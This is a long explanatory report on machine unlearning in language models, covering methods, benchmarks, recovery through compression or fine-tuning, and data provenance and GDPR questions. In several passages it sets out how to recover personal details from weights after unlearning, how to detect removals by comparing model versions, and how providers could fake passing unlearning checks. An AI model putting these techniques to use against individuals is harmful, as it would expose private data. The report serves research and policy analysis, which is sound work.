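Retraining, replay and sharding remove an item exactly, but all three require the rest of the training data. To remove one person's data from the model, the developer has to keep everyone else's, along with copies of works whose owners may since have opted out. Deleting the crawl after training is the safest course under copyright law, but it leaves the developer mainly with methods that cannot guarantee removal.

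FlexOlmo avoids part of this conflict because each data owner trains its own module and never hands over the data. The newspaper can keep its archive without relying on the mining exception, and the developer has no copy of the archive to store.

| Method | What someone must keep for it to work | Effect on the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | The whole dataset | Exact removal |
| Replay from a checkpoint | The whole dataset, checkpoints and a log of every step | Exact removal |
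| Sharded training | The whole dataset, divided into shards, and the saved copies | Exact removal, if requests do not depend on the model |
| Removable modules | Nothing, to drop a whole source; the rest of that source, to remove one item | Exact removal from that module |
| Differential privacy | A count of requests; the whole dataset, to train a successor | Influence limited in advance |
| Certified removal | The forget set, and the retain set or an estimate of its curvature | Bounded remainder, mainly in simple models |
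| Gradient and preference methods | The forget set, a sample of the retain set and, for NPO, the original model's probabilities | No guarantee |
| Distillation into a fresh model | The forget set and a large body of text without it | No guarantee |
| SHRED | The forget set | No guarantee |
| Deletion from a retrieval database | A record of where every copy of the document is | None |
| Output filter | The name or text to block, or a general rule | None |
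| Filter with a second model | The original model and the unlearned one | None on the original |

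## Whether unlearning works when it is tested

The methods that are practical for a developer to run for one erasure request, mainly the gradient and preference methods, do not guarantee removal, so only experiments can show whether they erased the nurse's profile.

### How researchers build a test

To test an unlearning method, researchers train a model on a dataset, choose part of the data as the forget set and apply the method. They also train a reference model on everything except the forget set. If the method worked, the two models should do equally badly on questions about the forgotten material and equally well on everything else.

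Nobody trains a second large language model on most of the web just for comparison, so most tests start from a finished model, fine-tune it on a small extra dataset, and then try to make it unlearn part of that dataset. The reference is the same finished model fine-tuned only on the rest of the dataset, which takes little compute. The comparison is clean, but the nurse's case differs because her profile was in the original training data among millions of other pages.

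### TOFU and MUSE

For Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, GPT-4 invented 200 authors and wrote 20 questions and answers about each. Nobody else has ever written about these people, so whatever a model knows about them comes from the fine-tuning. The task is to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of them. To measure forgetting, the researchers compute a ratio for each question:

truth ratio = average probability of several wrong answers / probability of the right answer, reworded

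Maini and colleagues reword the right answer because the model may favour the exact phrasing it trained on. If the model gives the right answer a probability of 8% and the wrong ones 2% on average, the ratio of wrong to right is 0.25, and the model evidently knows the fact. A model that knows nothing should score near 1. A statistical test compares the ratios of the unlearned and reference models. A result close to 1 means the test found no difference, and a result close to 0 means the models clearly differ. None of the four methods they tried was effective.

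Later that year *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) reported a score of 0.99 for forgetting two authors, but that test used only 40 questions, and a statistical test can easily miss a difference with so few. The method also leaves the original weights unchanged and uses a second model to correct the output, so anyone who has the weights can still get the answers.

In *MUSE*, Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024) used real text from the Harry Potter books and from BBC news articles published after August 2023. They scored eight unlearning methods on models with 7 billion weights against six criteria. The first three criteria in the table matter to the person whose data it is, and the other three matter to the company that runs the model.

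| Criterion | What the researchers check |
|---|---|
| No verbatim memorisation | How closely the model continues a passage in the original words |
| No knowledge memorisation | Whether it answers questions about the text |
| No privacy leakage | Whether a membership test can still pick out the forgotten text |
| Preserved ability | Whether it answers questions about related material it should keep |
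| Scale | What happens as the forget set grows |
| Successive requests | What happens after each further removal |

Most methods reduced both kinds of memorisation, but only one avoided severe privacy leakage. The preference method NPO was among the best at forgetting, but it sharply reduced the model's general ability. It also performed poorly with large forget sets and successive unlearning requests.

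*SAUL* (2026) gives newer results for the Harry Potter books on Llama 2 7B. All scores except leakage measure overlap with the correct text, out of 100. A leakage score of zero means a membership test performs the same as on the retrained model. A negative score means the forgotten text still looks familiar, and a positive score means it looks abnormally unfamiliar.

| Model | Wording of the books | Questions about the books | Privacy leakage | Questions about related material |
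|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 59.4 | −57.5 | 66.9 |
| Retrained without the books | 14.3 | 28.9 | 0 | 74.5 |
| Unlearned with SAUL | 0.0 | 0.8 | −16.7 | 48.3 |

The retrained model still scores 28.9 on questions about books it was not trained on, presumably because the related material, a fan encyclopaedia, covers much of the plot. The unlearned model scores almost zero, so the method suppressed information that the model could legitimately have learned elsewhere. Its score on the material it was meant to keep also fell by more than a quarter. Another method in the same comparison reduced leakage to −2.1, but its score on the related material fell to 39.0. Either method could satisfy a publisher who only wants the model to stop reciting its books, but probably not the developer.

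### What newer tests have added

Which unlearning method ranks best can depend on the measures used. Xu and colleagues describe OpenUnlearning, a 2025 project that runs many methods on TOFU under matched conditions with 16 measures. The basic two-term gradient method strongly suppresses the forgotten answers, but it scores badly on privacy because the resulting model is so unlike the retrained model. If the privacy score is left out, it ranks ahead of its rivals.

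Other researchers have tested the same facts with different questions. *FAME* (2025) uses fictional actors in several languages, because earlier work had found that unlearning in one language need not carry over to others. *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026) tested models on TOFU's invented authors in five languages, and found that switching language was enough to change whether a model was judged to have forgotten them. A developer that tests the nurse's case only in the language of the local newspaper could miss such a difference.

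Asking the same question many times also matters, because even a small chance of a revealing answer grows with each try. Leak@k, a 2026 study cited by Xu and colleagues, samples many answers from models and finds leaks that a single answer misses.

*What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?* (2026) tests whether a model that handles pictures and text has forgotten a whole person. It checks whether questions can still retrieve the person's details, link them to the right identity or reconstruct them from what remains. Forgetting a whole person comes closer to meeting an erasure request than deleting one document does, because the nurse wants the model to stop connecting her with cancer, whichever page it learned that from.

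Removal requests also arrive one after another. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that current methods are not ready for successive requests, and notes that most experiments use models with fewer than 10 billion weights. Lee and colleagues tracked whether the model kept its ability through successive requests, but Xu and colleagues point out that they did not track whether the earlier removals still held. A developer that handles the nurse's request in January and a thousand others by June would need to test the nurse's removal again.

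### Compressing the weights

Before running a model, companies often compress it by storing each weight with fewer digits. This is called quantisation, and it can undo unlearning. With 4 bits, a weight can take at most 16 values. Suppose the allowed values are multiples of 0.1. If a weight was 0.32 and unlearning moved it to 0.34, compression rounds both to 0.3 and the change disappears. Methods designed to preserve the model's abilities are especially vulnerable, because they move the weights as little as possible.

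*Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) first reported this effect. In one example, compressing the model brought its knowledge of the supposedly forgotten material back to about 89%.

In *DurableUn*, Khan and Sohel (2026) repeated the experiment with seven methods on Llama 3 8B. They measured how many of 400 questions about TOFU's invented authors the model still answered correctly.

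| Method | Forgotten questions, before compression | Forgotten questions, after 4-bit compression | Retained questions, before compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 2.8% | 26.2% | 52.1% |
| SCRUB | 3.7% | 21.2% | 52.6% |
| Gradient difference | 0.8% | 15.1% | 51.0% |
| SalUn | 1.1% | 5.1% | 54.1% |
| DurableUn-SAF (their own) | 4.0% | 4.4% | 4.5% |

Unlearning failed from the start with the other three methods, including NPO, and their models still answered more than 57% of the questions. Khan and Sohel used the same training settings for every method, and those settings may not have suited these three.

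The paper's own method is the only one in the table that kept its result under compression in every run. But its model failed on 95% of the questions it was supposed to remember, so it resisted recovery mainly by forgetting nearly everything. With less pressure to resist compression, the model kept more ability and forgot less.

Khan and Sohel call 8-bit compression harmless because every method scored zero afterward on the questions the models were meant to forget. That result looks doubtful because NPO, which had not forgotten anything, still scored 61.3% after the harsher 4-bit compression. Its zero at 8 bits more likely means that the simulated compression damaged the model. Khan and Sohel also studied only models that keep the unlearning in a separate add-on module. When they merged the module into the main weights before 4-bit compression, the forgotten answers did not come back.

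Two newer methods did better on the MUSE material. With the method in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), the score on questions about the Harry Potter books fell from 30.9 to 25.5 after 4-bit compression, so none of the unlearned knowledge returned. On news articles the score rose from 19.4 to 28.8, so some of it returned. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) takes compression into account during unlearning and reports much more durable forgetting with about the same general ability.

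A regulator who tests the full-size model may therefore be testing a version that no customer uses. The developer can test the compressed version that it runs itself, but if it publishes the weights, it cannot control how others compress them.

### Personal details that came back

Books are poor stand-ins for personal data because a novel's plot is connected to many other facts, whereas nobody can work out one person's postcode from another's. Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026) therefore invented 400 people for *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, giving each a year of birth, blood type, postcode and social insurance number. They trained DeepSeek-7B and Qwen3-8B until the models could recite all these details, then used five methods to remove the details of a few people.

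The next test simulated an auditor who has the weights, the question and the whole answer except the detail itself. The auditor considers only possible answers, such as letters and digits for a postcode, and checks how the model ranks them. The table shows the results for a method that trains the model to reply "I don't know". An error of 0 means that every detail was right, and guessing blood type at random would give an error of about 0.88.

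| Detail | Error when someone just asks | Error in the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Social insurance number | 0.53 | 0.33 |
| Postcode | 0.47 | 0.13 |
| Year of birth | 0.82 | 0.03 |
| Blood type | 0.85 | 0.10 |

The model had learned to refuse, and it still knew nearly all the birth years. Gradient ascent failed differently. One version produced nonsense when asked for postcodes, which looked like perfect forgetting, yet the audit recovered about 97%. Unlearning had pushed the right characters so far down the model's ranking that their position gave them away. (The score counts matching characters, and this forget set covered only five people.)

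The same audit found nothing beyond chance in a model that had never trained on these people, which is reason to believe the recovered details came from the weights and not from lucky guesses.

NPO resisted the audit best. The audit barely improved on the answers the model gave without it, although NPO had removed less information about years of birth to begin with. Even so, when Hu and colleagues listed the postcodes the model ranked most likely, the closest was nearer to the true one than the closest of an equal number of random guesses. Settings that resisted the audit also tended to reduce the model's general ability more.

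Compression alone restored little of the unlearned information here. A developer that tests only whether compression restores it could pass a model from which an auditor could still extract the nurse's date of birth.

Whether this matters legally depends on who has the weights. Customers of a chatbot can't see how it ranks every possible character, so by the EDPB's test this audit is hardly a means "reasonably likely" to be used against a closed service. Once the developer publishes the weights, anyone with some skill can run the audit.

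### Further training

Other companies routinely fine-tune published models, and this can unintentionally bring back unlearned material. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), Deeb and Roger fine-tuned unlearned models on some of the facts that the methods should have removed. The models then regained 88% of their original accuracy on other unlearned facts, which could not be inferred from the first set. Fine-tuning could not have restored those facts if the methods had removed them.

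Their results also suggest that facts from a model's original training come back more easily than facts researchers added by fine-tuning. If so, tests like TOFU overstate how well unlearning works in cases like the nurse's.

Researchers disagree about what text a test should assume an attacker has. *FIT to Forget* (2026) puts five open models through a series of removal requests, then fine-tunes them only on retained or unrelated text, because it treats giving an attacker the forgotten text as unrealistic. That assumption is fair for a leaked medical file but seems wrong for the nurse, whose profile may still be on the newspaper's website.

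A recovery test can also wrongly suggest that a model still holds information. Xu and colleagues cite a study in which one kind of attack drew out strings that the model had never learned. The retrained reference should therefore undergo the same attack or further training as the unlearned model.

In tests by Xu and colleagues on Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, PISCES held up better against further training than rival methods. PISCES edits the parts of a model that respond to a chosen concept, but it depends on finding those parts. It also removes concepts, such as a famous wizard, which is quite different from removing one nurse's medical history.

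### Membership inference and one person

Membership inference relies on a model usually predicting text it trained on better than text it has never seen. The tester measures the model's loss on a document and classifies the document as training data if the loss is below a threshold. Better versions adjust for how predictable the text is in general.

Suppose the nurse finds a very good test. It detects 90% of the documents that were in the training set and gives a false alarm for only 1% of the others. One document in 10,000 of the kind she is testing was really in the training set. Among a million such documents:

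| | Test says "in training set" | Test says "not in training set" |
|---|---|---|
| Really in (100) | 90 | 10 |
| Really not in (999,900) | 9,999 | 989,901 |

Of the 10,089 documents that test positive, 90, or about 0.9%, were in the training set. For a positive result to be right even half the time, the test could wrongly flag only about one in 11,000 documents that were not in the training set.

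The weakness comes mainly from the starting odds. If the developer's public summary lists the newspaper among its sources, and the nurse can argue that her page had a 50% chance of being included, the same positive result is right 99% of the time. In that case, most of her evidence comes from the summary. A developer that still has its training data doesn't need the test, because it can look the page up.

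A negative result doesn't prove much after unlearning either, because the threshold test only detects text that looks familiar to the model. In Khan and Sohel's experiment, a score of 0.5 would mean that a membership test cannot tell forgotten answers from answers the model never saw. The original model scored 0.71. All four published methods that managed to forget scored 0.000, which is a failure because a score of zero separates the two groups perfectly. The forgotten answers had become so improbable to the model that they stood out, and anyone who reversed the test could identify them.

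Membership inference is much more useful when a developer applies it to thousands of documents at once. The developer can compare the average result for everyone who asked for erasure with the average for a retrained model, so a few false alarms hardly matter. Lee and colleagues use it this way.

### Whether an outsider can check

All the tests so far rely on a tester who wants the truth. The nurse and the regulator also have to consider that a developer may claim to have unlearned her data when it has done nothing.

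In *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2022), Thudi, Jia and colleagues argue that a model's weights cannot show whether it was trained on a given item. At each training step, the program averages the weight changes that a small batch of items would cause and applies the average. Suppose the nurse's profile would change one weight by 2 and another page would change it by 6, for an average of 4. Two unrelated pages that would change it by 3 and 5 give the same average. If the averages match for every weight, the resulting model is the same, so a log that lists the unrelated pages fits it as well as the true log does.

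With billions of weights, the match is only approximate, but a developer has an enormous dataset to search for suitable pages. Maini and colleagues summarise the result as showing that auditing is sometimes impossible even with the whole history of the training run. Thudi and colleagues conclude that the only claim a developer can make that others can check is that it ran a particular algorithm designed for inspection.

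Some verification methods try to solve this problem by letting people mark their data. For example, someone adds an unusual pattern to their photographs before a company collects them, and later checks whether the model still reacts to it. The nurse cannot do this, since she did not write the article. The method is also open to cheating. *Verification of Machine Unlearning Is Fragile* (Zhang, Chen et al., 2024) presents two ways for a dishonest provider to pass the existing kinds of checks and still keep the information.

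Regulators could still make cheating unprofitable. Lin, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Forgetting*, treat auditing as a game between a company and an auditor. The company chooses how thoroughly to unlearn, expressed by the ε of approximate unlearning, where a smaller ε means more thorough removal. Thoroughness costs it accuracy:

loss of accuracy = G × (share of data deleted)² / ε

G is a constant that depends on the model. Halving ε doubles the loss, and doubling the share of deleted data quadruples it. The auditor cannot see ε. She runs a number of statistical tests and, if any of them fails, fines the company and orders it to unlearn properly. If each test has a 20% chance of catching a careless company, ten independent tests catch it 89% of the time. (False alarms build up in the same way: with a 1% rate per test, ten tests would wrongly accuse an honest company almost 10%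 of the time.)

Lin and colleagues derive two results from this model. First, when deletion requests increase, the auditor can sometimes inspect less, because the company has more reason to do the unlearning poorly and its failures are easier to see. Second, an auditor who announces how much she will inspect gets better value than one who keeps it secret, because the company adjusts its behaviour to the announcement.

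The second result seems more useful, and it fits ordinary experience with speed cameras. Lin and colleagues support the first result with recent reductions in audits in China, but those could have many other causes. The formula for lost accuracy comes from simple models with proven guarantees. Nobody has such guarantees for a large language model trained with gradient methods, so an auditor of a chatbot would not know how likely each test is to catch a cheat.

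### What the removal itself reveals

Unlearning can reveal who asked for it. Someone who has the model from before and after the nurse's request can query both about her. If the old model readily completes the sentence about her cancer and the new one does not, they learn both the sentence and that the developer removed it. An attacker would compute the same gap in probability that Tiwary, Srivastava and A.P. propose to show to a regulator.

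Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning*, review earlier attacks of this kind. In one, the attacker compares a model's predictions before and after removal to detect that someone's record was in the training data, more reliably than with an ordinary membership test. In another, the attacker reconstructs features of the deleted data from the two models. Retraining from scratch does not prevent these attacks, because the retrained model also differs from the old one. Xu and colleagues list a 2025 paper on extracting data after exact unlearning.

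Zheng and colleagues object that an attacker rarely has both the old and new versions of a model, since companies normally replace the old one at once. That is true of a chatbot on the developer's own servers, unless someone saved the old model's answers, but when weights are published, other people still have copies of the old version.

They then show that the unlearned model alone can be enough to reveal what was removed. They removed a whole category from image classifiers trained on four standard datasets, then tried to infer which one was missing. Some of their attacks used the weights and others only the model's predictions, and they worked against five unlearning methods. A missing category is much easier to detect than one missing person because removing it changes the model more. The attacks would matter to the nurse only if she were almost the only person whose data the developer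 removed.

Handling many requests together gives some protection because it hides whose request caused each change, but an attacker who already suspects the nurse can still test her name on both models. The developer could also avoid publishing a new version soon after a single well-known request.

### Leftovers outside the weights

Unlearning is easier to test when the data sits in a chatbot's memory or a document store. Xu and colleagues describe an audit that planted invented secrets in 50 long chat histories and then deleted them. When the auditors deleted only the raw messages, the most effective probes still extracted about a fifth of the secrets from summaries the system had written earlier. Rewriting the summaries halved that share, and deleting everything derived from the messages brought it to zero. The auditors did not check whether later updates could bring the secrets back.

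A second experiment in the same survey removed medical questions from both a model and its memory. Afterwards, searches of the memory returned none of the removed items, but the model still answered 73% of those questions correctly. Some of those answers could come from general medical knowledge, but again, only comparison with a model retrained without the questions could show whether they do.

### Which measure fits which demand

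Each of these measures can support a particular legal claim if the developer applies it to the version of the model that people use, though none was designed for a court.

| Measure | Demand it could support | Main weakness as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Verbatim reproduction, over many attempts | Copyright: showing that the weights no longer hold a work, as the Munich order on song lyrics would require | Misses facts in other words, so it says little about personal data |
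| Questions about a person, in several wordings and languages | Erasure: showing that users cannot get at the data | Covers only the questions that someone thought of |
| Audit of the model's probabilities, before and after compression and further training | Erasure: the EDPB's test for whether a model is anonymous, above all for published weights | A stronger attack may come later |
| Membership inference on many erased items | Records: the developer's duty to demonstrate that its procedure works | Nearly worthless for one person |
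| Accuracy on retained material, group by group | Bias testing, and the accuracy that the AI Act requires of high-risk systems | Needs to know who belongs to which group |
| Record of which unlearning algorithm the developer ran, and on what | Records, and erasure if the algorithm is exact | Depends on the developer's honesty, or on an inspector who watches it run |

The nurse's strongest evidence would be a failed test. If the model still reveals her illness when asked a simple question, the developer has plainly not removed it, and nobody needs a statistical argument to show that. She learns much less from a passed test, and the developer's case then depends on how hard it tried to get the model to reveal the illness.

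## Proving where data came from without keeping it

Suppose the developer deletes the nurse's profile and trains its next model without it. The newspaper's page is still online, so the next crawl will collect the profile again unless the developer has kept enough information to recognise it. The developer also needs evidence of when it copied the article, because the newspaper may ask in two years whether that was before or after the opt-out. Several techniques let a developer keep a small trace of a document after deleting the document itself.

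| Technique | What the developer stores | What it can prove later |
|---|---|---|
| Source index | Web address, crawl date and the state of the opt-out that day | Whether it was free to copy the page |
| Dataset versions | A change log for each version | Which models trained on a version that held the page |
| Exact hash | A short code computed from the text | That a text is, character for character, the one it deleted |
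| Near-duplicate fingerprint | A hundred or so numbers computed from the text's phrases | That a text closely resembles the deleted one |
| Suppression list | Codes, addresses or names, with the date of each request | That it had a means of refusing the page |
| Cryptographic commitment | One code for the whole dataset | That the dataset has not changed since a given date |
| Output tracing | The complete training data in searchable form | Where an answer's wording appears in that data |

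Output tracing is the exception, since it works only if the developer keeps everything.

### Addresses, dates and versions

An index entry for the nurse's profile might contain:

```
address:  localpaper.example/people/ward-nurse
crawled:  2026-03-01
opt-out:  none on that date
dataset:  in version 1, removed from version 2
```

With this entry the developer can show that it copied the page a month before the newspaper opted out on 1 April, even though the text is gone. The CNIL does not require such detail, but at 200 bytes an entry, an index of a billion pages takes up only 200 gigabytes. The EDPB also recommends timestamping scraped data in its draft on web scraping, though mainly for accuracy. If an address contains someone's name, the developer can shorten it to the newspaper's domain after an erasure.

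The last line of the entry depends on version numbers. If the developer trained the first model on version 1 of the dataset and the second on version 2, it can tell the nurse which model learned from her profile. Anyone who has both versions of the dataset can see what the developer removed, as with two versions of a model, so removing many people's data in one update is safer. The CNIL recommends telling re-users about the different versions of a shared dataset. It also suggests logging downloads or supplying the data through a programming interface, so that the publisher knows whom to notify of an erasure.

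### The next crawl

A hash function turns a text of any length into a short code. SHA-256, a common one, produces 64 characters. The same text always gives the same code, and there is no known practical way to recover the text from the code. A keyed hash also mixes in a secret number, the key, so only someone who has it can compute the code.

On 5 January 2027 the developer acts on the nurse's request. Its software strips the page code from the profile, converts the text to lower case and computes a keyed hash. It does the same for the page's address. The developer adds both hashes and the date to its suppression list and deletes the profile. On 1 March its crawler runs again.

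| What the crawler meets | Address code | Text code | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| The newspaper's page | Match | Not needed | The crawler skips the page |
| The hospital's word-for-word copy | No match | Match | The crawler downloads the copy, recognises it and discards it |
| An aggregator's copy with ten words changed | No match | No match | The crawler stores the profile again |

The aggregator's copy gets through because hash functions are designed so that changing even one comma produces an unrelated code. The hospital's copy would also get through if someone had added "reprinted with permission" at the bottom.

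Near-duplicate fingerprints compare phrases. A 600-word profile contains 598 runs of three consecutive words. If the aggregator's ten changes are well scattered, each spoils three of those runs, so the two versions share 568 phrases out of 628 different ones between them:

similarity = shared phrases / all different phrases = 568 / 628 = 0.90

The developer can work this out later without storing the phrases. A method called MinHash applies, say, 128 different hash functions to all the phrases in a text and keeps only the smallest result from each. For each function, the smallest result across two texts comes in effect from a phrase drawn at random from both texts together, and the texts' numbers match only if both contain that phrase. The chance of a match on each number therefore equals the similarity. The aggregator's copy should match on about 116 of the 128 numbers and an unrelated article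 on almost none. If the crawler discards everything that matches on at least 90, this copy has practically no chance of getting through. Many developers already use this kind of check to remove duplicates, so it adds little extra work.

The fingerprint still misses short quotations. Suppose a 2,000-word forum thread quotes the 30 words about the nurse's cancer. The thread and the profile share 28 phrases out of 2,568, a similarity of 0.01, so their fingerprints would agree on one or two numbers out of 128, and the sentence she most wanted removed would go into the new dataset. The developer could fingerprint each paragraph separately, which would catch the quotation but not a paraphrase or a translation. To catch those, the developer has to search for her name, which means storing the name or a keyed hash of it. That search will also discard pages about other people with the same name.

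### Fixing a dataset's contents without revealing them

The developer wrote the index itself and could have changed a date afterwards. A cryptographic commitment would reveal such a change. The developer hashes each document together with its index entry and a random number called a salt. It then hashes the resulting codes in pairs, and repeats this until a single code, the root, remains. This structure is called a Merkle tree. The developer publishes the root, or deposits it with a regulator, on the day training starts. Any later change to a document or date would produce a different root, but nobody can recover the dataset's text from the root.

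To prove that the dataset contained a particular article, the developer hands over the article, its index entry, its salt and the code paired with it at each level. A billion documents need 30 levels, so these codes take up just under a kilobyte.

The developer can erase a document without breaking the scheme. It deletes the nurse's profile, her index entry and the salt but keeps the hash, so the root remains valid for every other document. The EDPB (2026) considered this arrangement in its final guidelines on blockchains, which pose the same problem because their records are so hard to delete. It accepts that once the salt is deleted, nobody should be able to link the hash to the original data, as long as the hash function remains unbroken and nobody has leaked the salt.

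The EDPB makes no such reservation about "perfectly hiding" commitments, which it considers useless to anyone once the original data and the accompanying secret are gone. One well-known example is the Pedersen commitment, calculated modulo a large prime number:

C = g^m × h^r

Here m is the document's hash, r is a random secret, and g and h are fixed public numbers. Every other document has some r that would give the same C, so once r is deleted, C is equally consistent with every possible text.

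However, once the developer deletes the secret, it can no longer prove that the missing document was, for example, a profile of a nurse and not a pirated novel. A commitment also doesn't prove that the developer trained on the dataset it committed to, since the developer could deposit the root of a clean dataset and train on another.

### Tracing an answer to its sources

The nurse may be more interested in where a chatbot got a sentence about her. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) built *OLMoTrace*, a tool that looks for an answer's wording in the training data of OLMo, a family of open models from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI. The data contains 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens, and a search takes 4.46 seconds on average. The search is fast because the tool's index sorts every position in the data by the text that follows it, as a dictionary sorts words, so the tool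 can find a phrase by halving the list about 42 times. It keeps the matches that are long and contain rare words, and retrieves up to ten documents for each.

Liu and colleagues warn against treating a match as the cause of an answer, and point out that the tool can expose personal data. It would give the developer an excellent way to find the nurse's pages when she writes in, but if it were public, her neighbours could use it to find them too.

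Edited copies are a problem here too. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. It did well on snippets of seven tokens, but beyond 15 tokens it scored 30 to 45 points below a rival method on a measure of how high the true source ranks in the results. Each renamed variable interrupts the match, so the software searches for short fragments that many documents share.

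Influence functions address cause directly. They estimate how an answer's loss would change if the developer retrained without one document:

influence = (gradient for the answer) × H⁻¹ × (gradient for the document)

H is the curvature of the loss, which certified removal also needs. A document scores high if training on it moves the weights in a direction that makes the answer more likely.

The CNIL mentions influence functions as a technique that might one day show how each item contributed to a model. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested three versions of them in *Under the Influence*. They trained one model on a full training set and another on the same set without any sentence that had a given property, such as a grammatical construction or a particular fact. Where only the first model learned the property, they knew the removed sentences had taught it and could check whether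 the influence scores picked those sentences out. The high-scoring sentences were relevant on average, but often they did not contain the property.

The models were small, trained on at most 5.6 billion tokens, and scoring took so much computation that the researchers had to sample five million sentences. They cite earlier work on models with 7 and 35 billion weights, in which documents supporting a fact were among the 500 most influential in only 30 to 55% of cases. In another study they cite, plain keyword search was better than an influence method at finding documents that state a fact. An influence score would be poor evidence that one profile in a local newspaper produced one sentence in a chatbot's answer, and computing the score requires the text of the profile.

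### Whether a code for someone is still personal data

The GDPR would not apply to a suppression list of keyed hashes if the hashes were anonymous. The Court of Justice considered coded data in *EDPS v SRB* on 4 September 2025. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU body that deals with failing banks, had asked former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular for their views on compensation. It passed 1,104 comments to the consultancy Deloitte with a code in place of each author's name, and only the SRB could link the codes to people. After five complaints, the EDPS found that the SRB should have told people that Deloitte would receive their data. The SRB challenged this decision, and the EU's General Court annulled it.

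The Court of Justice held that coded data are not personal data in all cases and for every person, according to its press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025). According to the full text, reproduced by the legal database Lexploria, the comments were still personal data for the SRB, which had the key. They might not be for Deloitte if it could neither undo the coding nor identify the commenters by cross-checking with other information. If the data may reach someone who can identify the people, they are personal data for that transfer and for that recipient.

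The Court still set aside the General Court's judgment and sent the case back. The duty to inform people applies when an organisation collects their data, and at that point the SRB knew who they were. The case arose under the data protection regulation for EU institutions, but the Court interprets "personal data" the same way there as in the GDPR.

The developer is in the SRB's position because it has the key to its suppression list, so the entries are personal data for it. The EDPB takes the same view of keyed and salted hashes in its blockchain guidelines. The EDPB also considers hashes without a key or salt generally too weak to protect personal data on a public blockchain. An ordinary computer can hash ten million names in a few seconds, so anyone can hash all the names in a phone book and look for matches.

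The ruling would help more if the developer could share the list with companies that cannot read it, but those companies could not use it to recognise anyone. The software firm that sells the applicant-ranking tool, for example, would need the key to compare its own data with the entries. It could then also hash the names of job applicants and find out which of them once asked an AI company to forget them. A company that crawls the web on the developer's behalf cannot treat the list as anonymous either. Under the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a consultation draft, the controller's knowledge determines whether data is anonymous for its processors too.

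In the same draft, the EDPB argues more broadly that people are identified if an organisation can distinguish them from others and treat them differently. Its example is an advertising company that recognises web users by a code derived from their devices, without learning their names. A suppression list of names works in much the same way, since its purpose is to recognise certain people and treat their data differently. The argument is weaker for a list of page hashes, because each hash identifies a document rather than a person.

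None of this makes the list unlawful. After a successful objection the developer must stop processing the person's data, which it can hardly do without recognising them, so the GDPR's exception for legal obligations should cover an entry that holds only what is necessary. A code and a date are enough, without the illness or the reason for the request. Regulators have accepted similar lists in direct marketing for years. The CNIL suggests adapting such "rejection lists" to web scraping, so that people can object before a developer collects anything. The law firm SKW Schwarz interprets the EDPB's scraping draft as allowing opt-out lists to make scraping pass a balancing of interests it would otherwise fail.

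The nurse can presumably also ask to be removed from the list. The developer should then warn her that its next crawl may collect her profile again.

The Commission proposed writing parts of the ruling into the GDPR's definition of personal data, a change the EDPB opposed, according to Stephenson Harwood's *The EDPB's guidelines on anonymisation*. Even if the proposal passes, it would mostly help recipients in Deloitte's position and do little for a developer that holds the key.

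### How dataset publishers have managed

Published datasets have often lacked even the simplest of these records. In 2023 the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers who audit AI training data, traced more than 1,800 text datasets. It found that popular hosting sites omitted more than 70% of licences and had error rates above 50%.

Its 2024 audit of 14,000 web domains measured how quickly permissions change. Within a year, new restrictions in robots.txt files had fully closed off about 5% of the text in C4, a widely used dataset that Google researchers made from a 2019 crawl. For text from C4's most important, actively maintained sources, the figure was 28%. Websites' terms of service restricted 45% of C4. If a dataset records no dates, nobody can tell from it which copies are older than the restrictions. Both audits predate the AI Act's training summaries.

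The Stack, a collection of openly licensed computer code, had an opt-out process early on. BigCode, a project led by the companies Hugging Face and ServiceNow, released it in 2022 with a search page where programmers could enter their GitHub username to see whether the dataset included their code. BigCode left out the code of those who objected when it made the next version, and users had to agree to move to the latest version. Before the second edition in 2024, it removed 1,561 repositories belonging to 91 users and organisations, out of more than 100 million. The number is probably small more because few programmers had heard of the dataset than because few would have objected. With the second edition, BigCode also switched to distributing identifiers, which are hashes of the files, and users fetch the code from the archive Software Heritage.

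LAION, the German non-profit from the Hamburg copyright case, had to remove material it could not lawfully look at. Its LAION-5B dataset consisted of links to more than five billion pictures, with captions. In December 2023 Stanford researchers reported that over a thousand of the links led to verified images of child sexual abuse, and LAION withdrew the dataset. It published a cleaned edition in August 2024, after removing 2,236 links that matched lists of addresses and image hashes from child protection organisations, so it never had to view the pictures. It also removed tens of millions of harmless entries so that nobody could find the illegal ones by comparing the two editions. People who had downloaded the original could use the new edition to clean their copies, but nobody could force them to.

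Common Crawl, the web archive behind C4 and many other datasets, has had the most trouble with removal. The *New York Times* counted at least 16 million records of its content in the archive and asked for their removal in July 2023. That November it said it was pleased that Common Crawl had complied. Two years later, according to PPC Land, *The Atlantic* reported that many *Times* articles were still there and that the archives appeared not to have changed since 2016. Common Crawl had told another group of publishers that the removal work was 50%, then 70%, then 80% complete. The *Times* now says it understands that most of its content is gone and that work on the rest continues.

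Common Crawl denies misleading anyone and says it stores its archives in an "immutable" file format that it cannot edit after publication. That is a weak excuse, because it could write new files without the unwanted pages and delete the old ones, although this would be expensive for an archive of that size. If the nurse made a request and the GDPR applied, the excuse would probably fail in law too, because the EDPB does not accept technical impossibility as a justification for breaking the GDPR.

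In September 2025 Common Crawl (2025) published a list of every legal opt-out request it had received, partly because many users of its data did not know about the requests. According to Search Engine Journal, the list includes the Associated Press, the BBC and hundreds of domains from the News/Media Alliance, an American trade body. MediaPost reports that the Alliance complains the list prevents future crawling but leaves old pages in the archives. According to Press Gazette, lawyers for another publishers' group, Digital Content Next, have since been examining whether Common Crawl's statements about removal amount to misrepresentation.

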